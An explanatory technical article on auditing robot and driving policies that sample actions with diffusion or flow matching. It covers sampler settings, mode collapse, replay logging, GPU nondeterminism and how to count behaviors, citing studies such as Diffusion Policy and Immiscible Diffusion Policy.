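# Auditing robot and driving policies that sample their actions

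## How a model turns random noise into an action

A generative action model is a neural network that turns random noise into the next movement of a robot or car, conditioned on data from the machine's cameras and other sensors. A procedure called the sampler applies the network step by step. Together, the network and sampler form a policy, which is a rule that maps observations to actions. Because the noise differs with each draw, the policy can act differently in the same scene. It may pass an obstacle on the left one time and on the right the next, and very occasionally it may produce a motion that hurts someone. Auditors try to find out which behaviors the policy samples, what triggers them, and how often the unsafe ones occur.

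*Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces robot manipulation from rule-based methods, which span the late twentieth century to the 2010s, through deep learning and imitation to systems built on large language and vision-language models. An engineer can read a rule and work out what the machine will do in a given scene, but has to run a sampling policy on that scene many times to learn the same thing.

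### Learning from demonstrations

Most generative action models learn from demonstrations. A person drives the car, or moves the robot by remote control, while a computer records the observations and accompanying actions. Training then adjusts a network until it reproduces those actions. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest version as supervised regression, in which the network predicts an action from an observation and the training program penalizes the difference between that action and the recorded one.

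The usual penalty is squared error, which fails when demonstrators disagree. Suppose a robot must get past an obstacle at position 0. It can pass at −1 or +1, and the demonstrations are split equally between the two. If the network outputs a single number c, its average squared error is ½(c−1)² + ½(c+1)², which simplifies to c² + 1. This is smallest at c = 0, which sends the robot straight into the obstacle. Outputting +1 would avoid the obstacle but double the error from 1 to 2. More data or a larger network would not help, because 0 already minimizes the squared error.

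The modes in this example are −1 and +1. Modes are distinct clusters of valid actions for the same observation. Koirala and Campbell (2026) give two realistic cases in *VGFM*. A robot can grasp an object in different orientations, and a car at an intersection can turn left or continue straight. Averaging the car's two actions would take it towards the corner between the roads. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) warn in *π0.7* that even with a large, varied robot dataset, naive training gives a model that averages different modes together.

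### From noise to action, step by step

Diffusion and flow matching keep the squared error and change what the network has to predict. Flow matching is the easier of the two to write down. The training program takes a recorded action a, draws a random vector w from a Gaussian distribution, picks a noise level t between 0 and 1, and blends them:

a_t = (1−t)a + t·w

At t = 0 the blend is the recorded action, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. As t grows, the blend moves in the direction w − a. The network receives the observation, the blend and t, and learns to predict that direction, which the literature calls a velocity. To generate a new action, the sampler draws a_1, the initial noise, and follows the predicted velocity û back from t = 1 to t = 0:

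â_0 = a_1 + ∫₁⁰ û(s, a_t, t) dt

Here s is the observation. A computer approximates the integral with a handful of finite steps. The notation follows *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (Patil, Biza and colleagues, 2026). Koirala and Campbell use the opposite time direction, with noise at 0 and the action at 1, so comparing formulas across papers requires checking the direction first.

Diffusion came to robot policies earlier and differs mostly in its bookkeeping. The network learns to predict the noise in a noisy action. In the version that Chi and colleagues adopted, generation runs through a countdown k = K, …, 1 with the update

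A^(k−1) = α(A^k − γ·ε(O, A^k, k) + N(0, σ²I))

Given the observation O, the model predicts the noise ε in the current noisy action. The sampler subtracts a portion γ of that predicted noise, adds a little fresh Gaussian noise of variance σ², and rescales the result by α.

A network that predicts the velocity also predicts, implicitly, the clean action, and the other way round. If x is the current noisy action and â the predicted clean one, the velocity is (x − â)/t, the formula of Koirala and Campbell with the clock reversed. Either kind of network can therefore serve as a denoiser, and the obstacle example has an exact solution. Given a noisy value x at noise level t, the Gaussian density puts the odds of +1 against −1 at exp(2(1−t)x/t²). The best prediction under squared error is the average of the two actions weighted by those odds:

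tanh((1−t)x/t²)

At pure noise, t = 1, the prediction is 0 whatever x is, the same useless average that plain regression gives. But x carries more information as the noise falls. For x = 0.2, the prediction at t = 0.5 is about 0.38, which corresponds to a 69% chance that the clean action was +1. At t = 0.1, it is practically 1.

The table shows one draw that starts from noise of 0.5 and takes five equal steps. Each of the first four steps moves the noisy action part of the way towards the current prediction, and the fifth moves it all the way.

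| Noise level t | Noisy action x | Predicted clean action | Part of the gap covered | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1/5 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 1/4 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 1/3 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 1/2 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | all | 1.00 |

Starting from −0.5 gives the same numbers with minus signs, and the robot passes on the other side. The prediction always has the same sign as x (or is 0), so a step from x towards the prediction cannot cross the obstacle. The sign of the initial noise therefore determines which side the robot passes on. A Gaussian draw is positive half the time, so the policy reproduces the even split in the demonstrations. If the initial noise is very close to 0, a sampler with few steps can stop short of both modes and return an action between them.

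In the first two rows, the noisy action moves towards the obstacle before it turns outwards. It turns when the slope of the denoiser at x = 0, which is (1−t)/t², rises above 1, at t ≈ 0.62. Every sample drifts inwards until the noise falls to that level, and then small differences grow. By t = 0.1 the slope has reached 90, and moving x from −0.03 to +0.03 changes the prediction from −0.99 to +0.99. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) treats the same two-point problem and finds that the branching follows the mean-field equation of the Ising model, a standard account of how a magnet acquires a direction as it cools.

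Trained networks have trouble with late stages that steep. In *Dense-Jump Flow Matching with Non-Uniform Time Scheduling for Robotic Policies*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) varied the number of sampling steps on simulated control tasks. On Walker2D, where a two-legged figure has to walk, success rose from 68.8% with one step to 84.6% with two, then fell to 66.6% with 64. The drop is surprising because smaller steps should bring the sampler closer to the true integral. Chen and colleagues attribute it to a velocity field that becomes more sensitive near the clean action, together with late steps that pull the output towards particular training actions. Changing the number of steps changes the policy, so an audit that runs a network with ten steps doesn't test the policy that uses two.

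### Action chunks and vision-language-action models

In practice, policies usually sample an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, rather than one action at a time. They execute some or all of the chunk, observe again and sample the next. "Diffusion Policy" (Chi et al., 2023), which established the approach in robotics, explains why with a task called Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can reach the block from the left or the right. If a policy samples each time step separately, successive actions can come from different modes, making the arm jitter between two routes that would each work. Sampling the whole sequence at once keeps the arm on one route.

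In the case Chi and colleagues illustrate, Diffusion Policy approached from either side equally often and kept to one side throughout each rollout (one complete run of the policy). Two earlier methods favored one side, and a third never settled on one. On a physical robot, Diffusion Policy completed Push-T in 95% of trials, against 20% for the better of two older methods. However, longer chunks make the robot react late to anything that changes while it carries one out. For most of their tasks, Chi and colleagues got the best results when the robot executed eight steps before sampling a new chunk.

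The largest current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take images and an instruction and output robot actions. Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text and adapt it to control robots. π0.7, which Physical Intelligence presented in April 2026, combines a vision-language model of 4 billion parameters with an "action expert" of 860 million, trained by flow matching. Ai and colleagues run it with five denoising steps per chunk of 50 actions, of which the robot executes 15 or 25. Most of their robots take 50 actions a second, so each random draw determines the next 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of motion.

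They address the averaging problem by labeling the training data in detail. The data include failed and clumsy attempts, and each example is tagged for speed, quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. At run time, the prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. In their tests, removing the tags made the model worse on every task they compared. However, the network has still learned from failures, and keeping those failures out of the samples depends partly on the prompt.

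### Where the variation comes from

A deterministic sampler's only source of randomness is its initial noise, so the same observation and noise vector always produce the same action. Patil and colleagues describe one such method, DDIM, as the standard choice for robot policies. In one of their examples, a simulated robot must reach a finish line past three levels of obstacles. They ran the policy with each of 300 noise vectors, reusing the same vector every time the policy sampled an action. The rollouts spread widely over the possible routes, and a few took a route that the demonstrations do not support.

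The noise vector in such a policy has an entry for every component of every action in the chunk, so no single sign determines the action. The action depends instead on which region of a high-dimensional space the vector falls in, and Patil and colleagues note that neighboring noise vectors can lead to substantially different actions.

Other samplers, such as DDPM, add fresh noise at each step, so the initial noise has much less influence on the final action. In *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) analyzed a sampler of this type, with a different noise schedule, for two equally likely points at −1 and +1. Early in sampling, the process pulls samples back toward the center, erasing any lead toward either point. When the weight of the clean action in the blend passes about 0.64, the center becomes unstable, and the sample tends to end up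 on whichever side the noise pushes it toward at that moment. They found signs of the same transition in trained image models, where output quality stayed roughly level as sampling started later, then fell sharply past a threshold. The threshold may be different for a robot policy, but recording the initial noise is not enough to reproduce a decision from any sampler that adds noise along the way.

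The observation also changes between draws. A robot that has executed half a chunk of actions has moved its arm and perhaps the object, and the lighting is never quite the same. The new observation makes some modes more likely and rules out others, so two rollouts from nearly identical starts can diverge even if every noise vector matches. An auditor can separate the two causes by redrawing the noise with the observation fixed, then varying the scene with the noise fixed.

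### Systems in use and the two safety questions

Several recent robot models generate actions this way. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) announced NVIDIA's GR00T 2 on November 9, 2026. According to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), GR00T 2 uses a single diffusion network to predict both the robot's actions and future camera images, a design called a world action model. *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a 6-billion-parameter model of the same name that denoises actions jointly with the predicted appearance, geometry and object content of the scene. The operator can switch those extra predictions on or off at deployment.

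General-purpose reasoning models now control robots too, but slowly. 易 reports that one inference by GPT-6 Astra takes 18.56 seconds, while one action prediction by the fast version of GR00T 2 takes about 124 milliseconds.

Models of this family are also used outside the laboratory. According to *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), by Physical Intelligence, outside companies have fine-tuned the firm's π models through a hosted service and run them on their own robots. One partner operates an unoccupied wheel loader that fills a dump truck.

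机器之心's *解码提速15.1倍、多任务性能不降* (2026) describes WAM-Diff2, from Fudan University and the company Yinwang. It converts a driving VLA that generates its output token by token into one that generates by diffusion and decodes 15.1 times faster. Some diffusion models that output tokens start from masked tokens instead of Gaussian noise. The equations above apply only to driving systems that start from continuous noise, so an auditor has to check what a system starts from.

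The safety of all these machines depends partly on which mode the sampler draws. Both −1 and +1 clear the obstacle, but one may pass close to a person, and a success rate that counts both as successes will not show this. It also will not show mode collapse, the loss of a mode that the training data contained, until the remaining route is blocked.

The other question is how often a draw is unsafe. Even a small probability matters because a robot makes so many draws. A robot that takes 50 actions a second and draws a new chunk after every 25 makes 7,200 draws an hour. If one draw in a million were dangerous, that robot would produce a dangerous chunk about once every 139 hours of motion, and a fleet of a thousand would produce one roughly every eight minutes.

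## Specifying the system to be audited

A rate such as one dangerous draw in a million applies to one particular setup. The trained weights determine only the denoiser. Someone has to choose how the sampler uses its predictions, what noise it starts from, how many of the resulting actions the robot executes, and which other programs can alter those actions before they reach the motors. Any of these choices can change what the robot does and how often it fails, so an audit has to record all of them and hold them constant.

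| Part of the system | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of the exact checkpoint file |
| Sampler | Type, code version, number and spacing of steps, noise added at each step |
| Initial noise | Distribution and scale, for every noise input the model has |
| Randomness | Random number generator, seed, order of draws |
| Action chunk | Length, number of actions executed, delay before execution starts |
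| Later stages | Normalization, smoothing, verifier, safety filter |

Even a model's name is not specific enough to identify the system being audited, because developers save many checkpoints during training. In *When One Step Is Enough*, Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026) tested two checkpoints of a VLA called LAP on a simulated obstacle course. With a single sampling step, LAP succeeded in 100% of trials after 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and in 71.5% after 10,000.

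### Samplers that should agree

In theory, it should hardly matter whether a policy uses DDPM, which adds noise as it samples, or DDIM, which is deterministic. With an ideal denoiser and small enough steps, these two standard samplers produce the same distribution of actions, although they turn the same initial noise vector into different actions.

Changing the sampler and the number of steps can greatly change how often a policy succeeds. *Consistency Policy* (2024) reports that Diffusion Policy succeeded in 79% of rollouts on Tool Hang, a hard simulated task, with 100 steps of DDPM, but in only 14% with 15 steps of DDIM. On the easiest task, both samplers reached 100%.

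That comparison changes the number of steps along with the sampler. *Stochastic Diversity Windows* (Lakhani, Wu et al., 2026) separates the two using a motion planner for a robot arm. With DDPM, which called the network 25 times, an average of 46 out of every 50 trajectories reached the goal without a collision. With DDIM and 15 calls, the average was 27. A hybrid that also used 15 calls, but kept DDPM's random steps where they influenced the result most, averaged 45. The loss therefore came mainly from removing the randomness, not from calling the network less often.

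In *Is Your Conditional Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?* (NeurIPS, 2025), Pfrommer, Dou and colleagues found that trained networks are not ideal denoisers even for the samples they generate, and proposed a measure of the discrepancy called Schedule Deviation.

To compute it for one observation, an auditor draws many actions from the policy and adds noise to them, as in training. Call the distribution of these noised actions at level t p_t. An ideal denoiser for the policy's own outputs would have a velocity v\* that carries p_t exactly from one noise level to the next. The network's velocity v carries it somewhere slightly different. Schedule Deviation is the rate at which the two results separate:

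SD(t) = ∫ |∂p_t^v/∂t − ∂p_t\*/∂t| da

Here the superscripts show which velocity moves the distribution. Probability that moves with velocity v changes at the rate −∇·(p_t v), and substituting this for both terms turns the integral into an average over the noised actions:

SD(t) = E[ |∇·(v − v\*) + (v − v\*)·∇log p_t| ]

The Schedule Deviation at one noise level is zero if the network is an ideal denoiser of its own samples. The total over all noise levels is an upper limit on how far the policy's noisy actions stray from the ideal path, measured by average total variation distance. The method needs no training data, but it takes a lot of computation. Averaging n estimates, each with N reference samples, takes n(N+1) complete draws. If n and N are both 100, that is 10,100 draws for one observation at one noise level. The divergence term also becomes slow to compute when actions have many components.

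Pfrommer and colleagues tested image generators and a planner that draws paths to the center of a maze. Schedule Deviation was high for the inputs where DDPM and DDIM produced different samples. Larger networks reduced it only slightly, and more training data sometimes increased it. Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the deviation to smoothness, because a network whose output has to change gradually with its input blends the velocities it learned for neighboring inputs, and a blend of two denoising flows is generally not a denoising flow.

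None of the experiments used a robot policy, although the maze planner comes close, with several routes of similar length from some starting points. The measure also doesn't show which sampler is better, or whether either one matches the demonstrations. An auditor who only has to choose between two named samplers can draw actions from both and compare them directly, which takes much less work.

### Fewer steps and fewer behaviors

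The number of steps matters even with a deterministic sampler. The Walker2D policy did worse with 64 steps than with two, and 64 steps was also not the best setting on two other simulated tasks. For a humanoid getting up from the floor, Chen and colleagues measured 76.4% success with one step, 91.2% with four and 88.4% with 64. For a hand turning a pen, average reward fell from 2.66 with two steps to 1.56 with 64, though success fell only from 87.2% to 85%.

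The spacing of the steps matters too. Chen and colleagues spent 63 of the Walker2D network's 64 steps on the noisier half of the schedule and covered the other half in one step. Success rose from 66.6% to 85% with the same weights and number of steps.

Large pretrained models are less sensitive to the number of steps. Sujit and colleagues compared one step with the developers' usual four to ten in six VLAs and a smaller baseline model. In 23 of 36 simulation comparisons, performance was equivalent within a margin of about 3 percentage points. More steps performed better in four comparisons, one step performed better in two, and seven were inconclusive. Using one step also made the models 1.6 to 4.8 times faster, so operators have a good reason to switch.

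But a policy's behavior can change a lot even when its success rate barely changes. The obstacle course in the same study has 24 valid routes. π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 88.5% of trials with ten steps and 87% with one, but the number of successful routes it used dropped from 19 to 8. With one step, LAP and two other models each used only a single route.

The obstacle example helps explain this, because its ideal denoiser predicts the average action when given pure noise. A sampler that takes only one step with that denoiser therefore always returns the average. With a trained network, one-step actions can vary only to the extent that the network departs from the ideal. The narrowing does not always occur, however. At a later checkpoint, π0.5 spread its successes across routes slightly more evenly with one step than with ten, although it succeeded less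 often.

Developers also train networks specifically for fast sampling. In distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce in one or a few steps what a "teacher" produces in many. *Consistency Policy* was an early robotic example. Its student favored one side of the Push-T block, but so did its teacher, so distillation was not the only cause. The paper attributes the bias to the deterministic sampler that both networks learned to follow. This cannot fully explain the bias, because a deterministic sampler with an ideal denoiser preserves an even split. Starting the student from noise with reduced variance also raised success on one task from 91% to 96%, but the paper acknowledges that this may reduce variety.

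Developers have since distilled larger models. *1Step-WAM* (2026) lists SnapFlow for VLAs and Flash-WAM for world action models. According to *One-Step Flow Policy* (2026), the distillation objective behind Consistency Policy tends to cover all the teacher's modes, while distribution-matching methods such as OneDP tend to concentrate on a few. The one-sided Push-T policy shows that a trained network can behave differently from what its objective favors.

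*From Flow to One Step* (2026) describes a student that learns from sets of teacher samples in order to keep several modes. The student succeeded in 68.6% of trials across eight simulated tasks, compared with 74.1% for its 50-step teacher and 16.3% for Consistency Policy. Success rates don't measure how many modes a policy keeps, so an auditor still has to count the modes of a distilled policy separately.

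### Noise scale, chunk execution and filters

The scale of the initial noise can determine whether a policy works at all. *LoRN* (Liu, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) multiplied the noise by a constant and measured success. Cosmos3-Edge, a world action model, failed when the constant was below 0.95 or above 1.05. DreamZero-14B, another world action model, kept its performance for constants from 0.1 to 1.2.

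A Gaussian vector with N entries has a length close to √N, which varies by a fraction of about 1/√(2N). For the 506,880 entries of Cosmos3-Edge's video noise, that is 0.1%, so training never includes noise even 1% longer than average. World action models have separate noise inputs for predicted video and for actions. In those Liu and colleagues tested, the actions depended more on the video noise, so recording only the action noise would miss most of what caused them. The specification must also state whether the operator reuses one constant noise vector, as Patil and colleagues did.

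The number of actions the robot executes from each chunk can matter just as much. On a set of long simulated tasks, Sujit and colleagues found that a model called X-VLA succeeded in 96.2% of trials when it executed 30 actions before sampling again, and in 10.6% when it executed one. Settings also interact, so testing each one separately can miss their combined effect. When π0.5 executed five actions per chunk, it scored 94.4% with either ten sampling steps or one. When it executed one action per chunk, it scored 85.6% with ten steps and 64.2% with one.

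Many robots use asynchronous execution, which means they keep moving while the network computes the next chunk of actions. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) gives an example in which the robot executes eight actions from a chunk of 12. If the robot waits for the chunk, it executes actions 1 to 8. If it keeps moving and the chunk arrives four time steps late, it executes actions 5 to 12. A test in which the robot waits therefore never runs actions 9 to 12, which are based on the oldest information by the time they are executed.

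Later stages can also change the mix of behaviors. Suppose the policy in the obstacle example draws four candidates, and a verifier picks one that goes left whenever there is one. The robot then passes on the right only if all four candidates go right, which happens one time in 16. An audit of the policy without the verifier would find an even split between left and right.

### Replaying one sampled action

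After an incident, investigators will want to reproduce the exact draw. Lakhani and colleagues write a sampled output as

x_0 = S(c, x_T, z_1, …, z_T)

where c is the observation, x_T the initial noise and z_1 to z_T the noise added at each step. A log has to preserve every one of these inputs, along with the settings in the table above. The observation should be the numbers that entered the network, after any resizing and normalization, and should include the instruction and the robot's measured state. The log also needs the raw chunk, so that an investigator can check the replay, and the commands that finally reached the motors.

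Storing the noise itself is the safest option and often takes little space. A 100-step DDPM policy for Push-T with 32 numbers per chunk needs about 3,200 numbers per draw. Cosmos3-Edge's video noise takes 2 megabytes per draw at four bytes a number, or about 15 gigabytes an hour at two draws a second.

A seed takes almost no space, but it reproduces the noise only if the same generator makes the same draws in the same order. If several robots share a generator, each draw depends on how many requests came before it. *CriticHack* (2026) avoided this by giving every episode its own seeded generator, which supplied the initial noise and the noise for every step. Its batched code reproduced one sampling chain exactly and gave the same outcomes as the original code on 16 test seeds.

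Even a complete log may not give an exact replay, because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor adds up thousands of numbers in an order that can depend on how many requests it handles together (the batch size), as *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), NVIDIA's standard matrix library gave a different result for the same input at 11 of 12 batch sizes than it gave when handling the request alone.

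These differences are usually tiny, but they can change a choice between discrete options. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) describes a network that assigns each frame of robot video one of a set of codes. When the network ran on two different models of NVIDIA processor, 2.5 to 8% of the assignments differed. A sampler whose noisy action lies close to the boundary between two modes could be just as sensitive.

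Investigators should replay a draw on the same type of processor, with the same software and batch size. Deterministic settings in common frameworks help, but *EigenAI* (2026) reports that they cover only some operations. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* cites one case in which fixing the order of addition reduced matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%.

Under asynchronous execution, the actions the robot executes also depend on when each chunk arrives. *DynamicVLA* (2026) describes a controller that discards every action whose scheduled time has passed, so if a chunk arrives one time step later in the replay, the robot skips one more action. The log needs to record the time of each observation, the time each chunk arrived and the position in its chunk of every action executed.

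Replaying a whole rollout is harder still. *Faster and Better?* (2026) documents that in the simulator RoboTwin, the episode seed does not control which instruction the robot receives, and the position of clutter can depend on how many episodes have already run. *WorldToken* (2026) reports evaluating each of 50 policies three times with identical episodes and seeds. A policy's best and worst success rates typically differed by 1.4 percentage points, and at most by 4.1.

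Physical robots vary more. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested the same checkpoints twice with objects in the same places, and in 40 of 100 paired trials, one run succeeded and the other failed. Failing to recreate an accident on the real machine is therefore weak evidence that the policy was not responsible.

### What access the auditor needs

Ordinary queries are enough to measure how often each behavior occurs. The auditor submits the same observation repeatedly, with the deployed settings, and records the actions. This also works through a hosted service, as long as the operator doesn't change the settings during the test.

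To reproduce a particular draw, the auditor must control the noise. With a deterministic sampler, the operator only has to expose the initial noise as an input. The auditor can then also vary its scale, or hold it fixed while changing the scene. Liu and colleagues needed only this access to train a separate network that improved a policy by choosing its noise. If the sampler also adds noise during sampling, the auditor needs access to its code to store and replace the draws at individual steps.

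To measure Schedule Deviation, an auditor must be able to call the denoiser itself with noise levels and noisy actions they choose. Having the weights makes this easier because software can then compute the divergence directly, but an auditor without them could approximate it by making many small changes to the input.

An auditor needs the weights, or an operator willing to run the calculation, to answer some questions. One is which internal features of the network led to an action. Another is how to change the noise most efficiently to make an action safer or more dangerous, which requires the gradient of the action with respect to the noise. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering* (Chen, Ruan and Kingston, 2026) computes that gradient through a one-step policy to steer the policy away from obstacles. The weights also let an auditor confirm, by comparing hashes, that the network on the robot is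 the one that was tested.

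## Measuring which behaviors a policy samples

Once an auditor has specified the system, they can find out which modes it uses by running it many times from the same starting point and counting how often each mode appears. But the wrong starting points, labels or sample sizes can hide mode collapse or make a deterministic policy look varied.

### The counting procedure

The auditor first chooses observations for which several behaviors are valid and equally good. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts the Push-T block 180° from its target orientation, so that turning it clockwise takes as much work as turning it counterclockwise. If it started 90° away, one direction would be shorter, and always choosing that direction would be sensible and wouldn't indicate collapse.

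Each count should come from a single starting state. Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, show why with a measure they call behavior entropy:

H = −Σ π(β) log_|B| π(β)

Here π(β) is the share of rollouts that show behavior β, and |B| is the number of possible behaviors. H is 0 if the policy always shows the same behavior and 1 if it uses every behavior equally often. But a policy with no randomness can also score 1, by going left from half the starting states and right from the other half. Jia and colleagues therefore also compute the entropy for each starting state and average the results, which gives that policy a 0.

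A policy can behave differently from run to run even if it always takes the same action for a given observation. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, ran several policies 1,000 times each in a simulated kitchen, where human demonstrators had done four chores in varying orders. A policy trained by plain regression varied the order about as much as one trained by flow matching. The regression policy can produce only one action per observation, so its variety came from differences between observations.

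From each chosen observation, the auditor samples many action chunks without executing them, then runs complete rollouts. Sampling the chunks takes little compute and shows whether the policy could act in more than one way at that moment. The rollouts show which behavior the robot ends up with. These results can differ because the robot samples again every few actions, and a small early tendency toward one behavior can grow.

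Zhang and colleagues label each rollout with the mode the robot attempted, whether or not it succeeded. Some earlier work, such as *Information Maximizing Curriculum* (2023), counted only successes. Suppose a policy goes left 50 times and right 50 times, and succeeds 50 times on the left but only 20 on the right. Counting only successes would put the left's share at 71% instead of 50%. If every attempt on the right failed, the count would leave out the behavior that most needs attention. Any rollouts that fit no mode need their own label.

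To compare the counts with the data, Zhang and colleagues use total variation distance:

D_TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_m |p(m) − q(m)|

Here p(m) is the share of rollouts in mode m, and q(m) is the share the mode should have. The distance is the smallest fraction of rollouts that must change mode for the two distributions to match. If the data contain two modes equally often, a policy that uses only one of them has a distance of 50%.

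The reference q should describe the data as presented to the network during training. In Push-T, 43.1% of the demonstrations turned the block one way and 56.9% the other. But every training batch paired each demonstration with its mirror image, so Zhang and colleagues compare the policy with an even split.

An auditor who tests several trained copies of a policy should compute the distance for each copy before averaging. If five copies always turn the block clockwise and five always turn it counterclockwise, pooling their rollouts gives a perfect score.

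### How many rollouts to run

If a policy uses a mode with probability p, then n independent rollouts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a mode with a probability of 2.4%, ten rollouts all miss it about 78% of the time, and 50 all miss it about 30% of the time. It takes 124 rollouts to bring that chance below 5%. A count of zero puts an upper limit on how common a mode can be (a later section covers such limits), but it doesn't prove that the policy never uses it.

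Small samples also exaggerate imbalance. Over 15 rollouts, a policy that used four modes equally would have an average total variation distance of 18% from an equal split, just by chance. With two modes and 50 rollouts, the figure would be 5.6%. Auditors should calculate this baseline before they call a policy unbalanced.

Drawing more samples can reveal a missing mode only if the policy still gives that mode some probability. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses "mode recall@N", the share of the demonstrator's behavior that lies in modes the policy reaches at least once in N draws. For a collapsed policy on a synthetic task with four modes, raising N from 10 to 100 barely increased the recall.

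### Balanced data, one-sided policies

Zhang and colleagues applied the counting procedure to Diffusion Policy on seven tasks. For Push-T, they trained ten policies, changing only the seed that determines random choices during training, and ran each policy 50 times.

On average, a policy turned the block in its favored direction in 97.6% of rollouts. Eight of the ten policies never turned it the other way, and the other two did so about 12% of the time. The favored direction varied from seed to seed, which rules out a built-in advantage for either direction.

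Chi and colleagues had illustrated an even split on Push-T with the same method. A published example of balanced behavior is therefore weak evidence that someone else's training run will produce a balanced policy.

The other six tasks gave similar results. Four used a simulated robot with two arms, and the modes differed in which arm acted or in how it placed or turned an object. In two of these tasks, which had four modes each, one mode never appeared. The last two tasks, putting a banana on a plate and putting a can in a bin, used a physical humanoid robot. Half of the demonstrations used the left hand and half used the right, but the trained policy used only one hand in each task.

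### Where the second mode goes

The collapse could have come from the data, the sampler or the network. To separate these possible causes, Zhang and colleagues built an "analytical" denoiser for Push-T, calculated directly from the expert chunks for one observation. It corresponds to the tanh formula in the obstacle example, with the expert chunks in place of −1 and +1.

The analytical denoiser turned the block each way about equally often with the same sampler and number of steps. This shows that the data contained both modes and the sampler could reach them, so the failure came from the trained network.

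They then gave the analytical denoiser and the ten trained networks the same 256 initial noise vectors and matched each output to the nearest expert chunk. The analytical denoiser's outputs matched 174 different chunks. The trained networks' outputs matched 2.6 on average, and three of the ten networks always produced outputs nearest the same chunk. The initial noise had almost no effect on the trained networks' actions.

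A third measurement shows where the influence of the noise disappears. Zhang and colleagues moved the noisy input along the line between the centers of the two modes, at the noise level where the modes start to separate, and recorded how far the predicted clean action moved. This "response range" was 4.29 for the analytical denoiser and 0.24 (5.6% as much) for the trained one.

In the obstacle example, samples from an ideal denoiser start to move apart at t ≈ 0.62. As a rough estimate, if a network had only 5.6% of the ideal slope at every noise level, its samples would not start to move apart until t ≈ 0.21. By then, they would have drawn close together around the network's average prediction, and a bias in that prediction toward one side could carry most of them to that side.

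Zhang and colleagues trace the weak response to how training pairs actions with noise. Each time the training program uses a chunk, it adds a new random noise vector unrelated to the chunk's mode. Robot actions have few dimensions compared with images, so noisy versions of different modes overlap heavily, and the network often receives nearly the same input with conflicting targets. It has to learn exactly how the average of those targets splits in two as the noise falls. If it learns too weak a split, small accidents of training determine which mode the policy keeps producing.

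Chew Chia and colleagues offer a different explanation. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so the demonstrations pair each image with only one action. A network trained long enough on little data can memorize these pairs, even if the demonstrator would have chosen differently on another day.

They tested this on their synthetic task, in which each observation consists of 16 numbers, only one of which matters. When the dataset had 1,000 observations with one action each, the policy's entropy was 0. When it had ten observations with 100 actions each, the entropy was 1. With 100,000 observations and one action each, the policy also learned to use all four modes, by generalizing across nearby observations.

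Neither explanation covers every result. Zhang and colleagues had many expert chunks for the same Push-T observation, so a lack of recorded alternatives can't explain the collapse there. Chew Chia and colleagues trained their networks with ordinary random noise, and the networks still kept all four modes when they had enough actions per observation.

Policies trained on few demonstrations can also avoid collapse. Jia and colleagues trained three diffusion policies that use past observations on 96 demonstrations of an obstacle course with 24 valid routes. The policies succeeded in 90 to 95% of rollouts. Their entropies were 0.86 to 0.90, equivalent to using 15 to 17 routes equally often. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a policy has collapsed just from knowing how a developer trained it.

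### Matching noise to actions

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose changes only the pairing of noise and actions during training. For a batch of B chunks, the training program draws B noise vectors as usual. It rescales the chunks so that each component has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the batch, and then chooses the pairing π that minimizes the total distance:

Σ_i ‖ã_i − ε_π(i)‖

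Here ã_i is a rescaled chunk and ε_π(i) is the noise vector assigned to it. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. Suppose a batch in the obstacle example contains the actions −1 and +1, and the noise values are 0.3 and 1.2. Pairing −1 with 0.3 and +1 with 1.2 gives a total distance of 1.5, while the opposite pairing gives 2.9. Over many batches, each mode becomes associated with its own region of the noise, without anyone labeling the modes.

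Changing only the pairing, with the same network design and sampler, raised the response range in Push-T from 0.24 to 1.93, which is about 45% of the analytical value. This is good evidence that random pairing contributed to the collapse.

The table compares standard training with noise matching. For Push-T, the success columns give the average share of the target that the block covered.

| Task | Valid modes | Rarest mode, standard | Rarest mode, matched | Success, standard | Success, matched |
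|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2 | 2.4% | 35.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack Blocks | 2 | 3.3% | 20.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place Bread | 2 | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Place Shoe | 4 | 0% | 16.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Rotate QR Code | 4 | 0% | 11.1% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Fruit-to-Plate (physical) | 2 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can-to-Bin (physical) | 2 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

The missing or rare mode returned in every task, though not always fully. The total variation distance for Push-T fell from 47.6% to 15%, still well above the 5.6% that chance would produce. For Place Shoe it fell to 13.6%, no more than chance would produce with 15 rollouts per policy. The physical results come from one policy per method and task, so they don't show how much the outcome depends on the training seed.

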